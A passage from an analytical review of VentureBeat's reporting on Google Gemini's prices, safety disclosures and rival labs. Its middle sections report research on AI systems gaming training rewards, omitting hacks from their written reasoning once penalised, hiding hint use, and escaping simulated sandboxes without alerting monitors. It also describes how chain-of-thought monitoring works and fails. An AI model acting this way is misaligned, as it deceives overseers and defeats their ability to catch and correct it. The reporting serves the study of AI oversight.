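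VentureBeat reported the new input price and the fall in the output price from $3.50 to $2.50, and correctly noted that the change favoured applications with long responses. It also said that Google had "eliminated the previous distinction" between thinking and non-thinking prices and that this removed a barrier to adoption. But it left out the old non-thinking price of $0.60, which its own April article had given, so readers could not tell from the article that the cheaper of the two prices had more than quadrupled.

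The omission probably began with Google, since Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick also mention only the fall from $3.50. They say the single price was meant to end "developer confusion", and VentureBeat repeated that explanation as fact. It did not mention that anyone using the April preview could keep the old prices until 15 July, a detail that would have helped the customers who lost most.

The obvious alternative was Flash-Lite, which could produce the summaries for a third less than the old non-thinking price. Google recommended it for work that needs "less model intelligence", so a company would have had to check that the summaries were good enough. VentureBeat described Flash-Lite as part of a "simultaneous release of three production-ready models", but Google had released it only as a preview.

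VentureBeat also wrote that Flash-Lite created "a new bottom tier", but Google had sold cheaper models before. In February, Willison had listed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at $0.075 and $0.30, the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash after the price cuts of August 2024. The new Flash-Lite cost a third more than 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the previous generation.

### Had Google taken "a more cautious approach"?

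In the June article, Nuñez wrote that OpenAI had recently faced scrutiny over the safety and reliability of its models, while Google had "pursued a more cautious approach", testing models extensively before calling them ready for production.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break a promise Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The promise seemed to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google was advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

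Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. The card did not mention outside testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. TIME reports that Google found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

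All of this was public before the June article. The dispute grew in August, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. They said Google had failed to honour commitments it made at an international AI summit in 2024, where companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

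PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of the first promise by publishing the card late, and openly broke the second by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was meeting its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers, adding that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also gave TIME the names of some outside testers, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. These answers supplied some of the missing information about five months after the release, and Google acknowledged that the institute had not received the model before the public did.

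Much of the disagreement is about when a model counts as released. Google treated the spring versions as experiments and previews, and said in May that a fuller report would come with the final version. It published a longer one in late June, shortly after declaring the model stable. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Their definition fits the purpose of a safety report better, because a model that can help with hacking is just as useful to an attacker during a preview as after the final release.

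VentureBeat's claim is true in the narrow sense that Google waited nearly three months between first offering Gemini 2.5 Pro and calling it ready for production. But Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick describe the stable version as identical to a preview dated 5 June, so that exact version had already been out for 12 days. People had been using earlier versions since March, and there was no safety report for the first three weeks.

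The comparison with OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as thin as Google's. On this evidence Google was no worse than its rivals, but its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show that it was more careful. VentureBeat's readers were deciding which company to trust with their data, and a sentence about the missing card would have given them a more accurate picture.

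### What Gemini costs now

Launch prices still change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after releasing them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheaper Chinese models as one source of pressure.

Google's prices have moved in both directions. Google Cloud lists the following standard rates per million tokens for December 2026, and the last column applies them to the same 5,000 reports:

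| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $30.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.80 |

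Argon and Carbon cost half as much until a promotion ended on 30 November. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also at a promotional price, which will double on 1 January 2027. Each model has a single output price that covers both the answer and the thinking, a structure Google introduced for Flash in June 2025.

The two 2.5 models still cost what they did in June 2025, but newer models with the same labels cost more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from the cheapest line, now costs the same as the old 2.5 Flash. After Google cut prices in August 2024, the same job would have cost $1.35 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, less than a tenth of its cost on Gemini 3.8 Flash even at the promotional rate. The newer models are far more capable, so a buyer gets more for each dollar on difficult work. An older model may be better value for simple summaries. Google also charges half the standard rate for jobs that can wait.

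## July 2025 to September 2026: warnings about oversight, chip deals and rival labs

In January 2025, VentureBeat praised a Gemini model that "shows its work", which it thought would help users verify conclusions. Six months later, Nuñez's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm* (2025) covered a research paper on using such written reasoning to catch a model that is about to misbehave. The paper also describes how AI companies' own training methods could destroy this opportunity.

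The article opened with scientists who had "abandoned their fierce corporate rivalry" to issue a joint warning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), has 41 authors, and the largest group, of 11, worked at Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, so the headline's claim that three companies had sounded an alarm is overstated. The headline also included the words "We may be losing the ability to understand AI", but nobody quoted in the article says this.

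### Why written reasoning can expose misbehaviour

Researchers call a model's thinking its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it can be informative, one of which is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

The other comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers in one direction only. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. A short calculation fits inside a single pass, but a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to go through the text. Similarly, people can do small sums in their heads but need paper for large ones.

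Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the text that leads to them. The reasoning is therefore under little pressure to look harmless and may contain things the answer would leave out. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the text and flag such passages so the company can block the action or have someone review it.

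Korbak and colleagues describe four ways that companies could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. If companies do much more training that rewards only the answer, nothing keeps the reasoning in readable English, and models drifted away from it in earlier experiments. If companies grade the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, the model may learn to produce acceptable text that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. Training the answers to please people can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network generates the answers and the reasoning. Models with new designs could also reason in numbers without writing any words.

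VentureBeat explained all four. The last became less hypothetical that October, when Nuñez interviewed the chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, who was "absolutely sick" of transformers.

The proposed remedy is for companies to measure how readable and complete the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model's reasoning became opaque during training, for example, its developer could go back to an earlier saved version. In October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presented an easy-to-run method in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer.

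Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show customers a model's reasoning. Publishing it would let users report problems, but it could also push a company to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe, for legal reasons or to protect its reputation. VentureBeat left this out, though it is relevant to Google's decision to hide Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking from developers. Hiding it may have had a safety benefit, as long as Google was reading the text itself.

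### How much can a reader verify?

A model that "shows its work" is easier to verify on some questions than on others. Readers can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. But they can't use the model's stated reasons to verify why it recommended one supplier over another, because those reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer.

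Nuñez reported good evidence of this problem. Researchers at Anthropic had put hints about the right answer into questions and measured how often models acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The rates were lower when the hint was dubious, such as a message that the model had "gained unauthorized access to the system".

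He called this "competing research", but Korbak and colleagues cite the same study and agree that written reasoning is incomplete. They point out that such tests mostly use simple questions, which a model can answer without writing down everything it uses. The 25% figure is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's tendency to write out its reasoning, but much weaker evidence about long, difficult tasks that the model needs the text to complete. VentureBeat didn't explain this difference, so readers could easily have concluded that one half of the article refuted the other.

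The ending is also less careful than the rest. Nuñez attributes to Bowen Baker of OpenAI the view that this may be "the last chance" to keep AI understandable, but in the posts he quotes, Baker only calls the opportunity "extremely fragile". Even so, this is much better safety reporting than VentureBeat's coverage of Gemini's first agents. Nuñez explained a mechanism and looked for evidence against it, while that coverage relied on Google's assurances.

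That October he covered Anthropic's research on interpretability, another approach to oversight, which examines a model's internal workings directly. Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability needed further breakthroughs before anyone could rely on it to supervise agents. This was partly why they wanted to protect written reasoning in the meantime.

### What happened to visible reasoning

Google later documented one of the predicted failures in its own training. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning also. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

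*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with such hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The two increases compound. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently went from about 11 to:

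126 × 0.364 = 46

A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed four times as many shortcuts as before, while the reasoning looked cleaner. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This is one small experiment, but it shows the predicted mechanism operating at a company whose staff had helped to write the warning. One of them, Anca Dragan, also introduced the Gemini 4 safety work publicly in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google cites the run with the penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

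Cheng raises another concern about Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every current model on a test of how well models can follow instructions about what their reasoning may contain. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. A high score gives a monitor less reason to trust the reasoning it reads, though it doesn't mean that the model conceals anything in normal use.

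In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported wider changes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before companies release them. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. This weakens the argument from the transformer's design, because as models can do more without writing, fewer dangerous tasks will force them to leave a written trace.

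Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

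The sandbox result matters because checking actions is the obvious fallback if written reasoning becomes unreliable, and that fallback was weakening too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful. In July 2025 Nuñez wrote that the window "could close forever — and soon", which went beyond his evidence at the time, though the part about speed now looks better founded.

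### Google's chips and Anthropic's million

In November 2025 VentureBeat reported on Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's own AI chips, and on Anthropic's plan to use up to one million of them. It is unconfirmed whether Nuñez wrote the article.

Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* advertises more than four times the performance per chip of the previous generation of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). That comparison doesn't help a customer choose between Google and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, an Ironwood chip performs up to 4.6 quadrillion calculations per second, and Google can link 9,216 of them into one system, so a million chips would fill about 108 systems.

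Google benefits from supplying Anthropic with computing power, even though Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Gemini. Google owns part of Anthropic, and its cloud business earns rent from the company whichever model does better. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many Google makes, so a very large customer spreads that cost over more chips. Anthropic gets a large supply of computing power without depending entirely on Nvidia.

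The deal is risky for both companies because Google cannot use a chip for Gemini while Anthropic is renting it, and Anthropic relies on a competitor that could favour its own models when chips are scarce. Even so, The Next Web reports that the deal will grow to 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and calls Anthropic the "anchor customer" for Ironwood and the generation after it.

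This complicates the contest in VentureBeat's launch reports, where one lab's gain is usually another's loss. When a business switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a customer but may get some of the money back when Anthropic pays it for chips. Google's rivalry with OpenAI had also spread beyond models. In October 2025 Nuñez covered OpenAI's developer conference under a headline that called ChatGPT "the new app store", and presented the company's plans as a challenge to Apple's and Google's app stores.

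### Baidu's scores against GPT-5 and Gemini

Also in November 2025, Nuñez reported on ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that could analyse images as well as text. Baidu said the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on several tests. A colleague credited the report to Nuñez in VentureBeat when covering Baidu's larger ERNIE 5.0.

The model's main selling point, reflected in its long name, is that it uses only about 3 billion of its 28 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, for any one token. This keeps the amount of calculation low, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, which takes about 56 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. According to The Decoder's *Baidu's latest ERNIE model brings visual reasoning to open-source AI*, the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and companies can use it commercially for free.

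On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, Baidu reported 87.1% for its own model, 78.2% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lead of nearly 11 points over Gemini would be valuable to a company that extracts figures from thousands of charts. But these tests covered documents and images, which Baidu designed its small model to handle, so they don't show that it is better than Gemini in general.

Nuñez presented the victory as Baidu's claim. The headline on his colleague's article was less careful, describing ERNIE 5 as "beating GPT-5 performance" without attributing the claim to Baidu. The Decoder also told readers that nobody outside Baidu had yet checked the scores. A technical buyer could check them fairly easily, because Baidu had released the model for download. Customers can't download Gemini or GPT-5, but they can run their own documents through all three models and compare the answers.

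### The coverage of 2026

Little of Nuñez's reporting on Gemini after 2025 can be confirmed beyond two spring 2026 articles, one about its Deep Research agents and the other about running Gemini on a server with no internet connection. He has no confirmed connection to VentureBeat's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 or its February 2026 article on new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The February article is still a useful example of how the site covers the race. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reproduces its opening, in which the simultaneous launches of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 "mark the opening salvo" in what unnamed "industry observers" were calling the AI coding wars. The article dates the OpenAI release to Wednesday, but Interconnects' newsletter post *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) dates it to Thursday,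 5 February.

The phrase "opening salvo" is hard to reconcile with that post, which says Anthropic's earlier coding tools had already put it well ahead in developers' attention. Interconnects found only "fine margins" between the new models, so a company already using one of them had little reason to switch because of launch-day results.

Both companies were also about to run Super Bowl advertisements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's "funny" but "clearly dishonest". Fortune (2026) wrote that a contest over model performance had become a fight over brand, trust and "safety narratives". Reporters therefore had companies' safety claims to check as well as their performance claims.

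By the time Nuñez's departure became public in early September, some executives and researchers at the labs were asking for help to slow the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because a lab that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on written reasoning. He had just written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.
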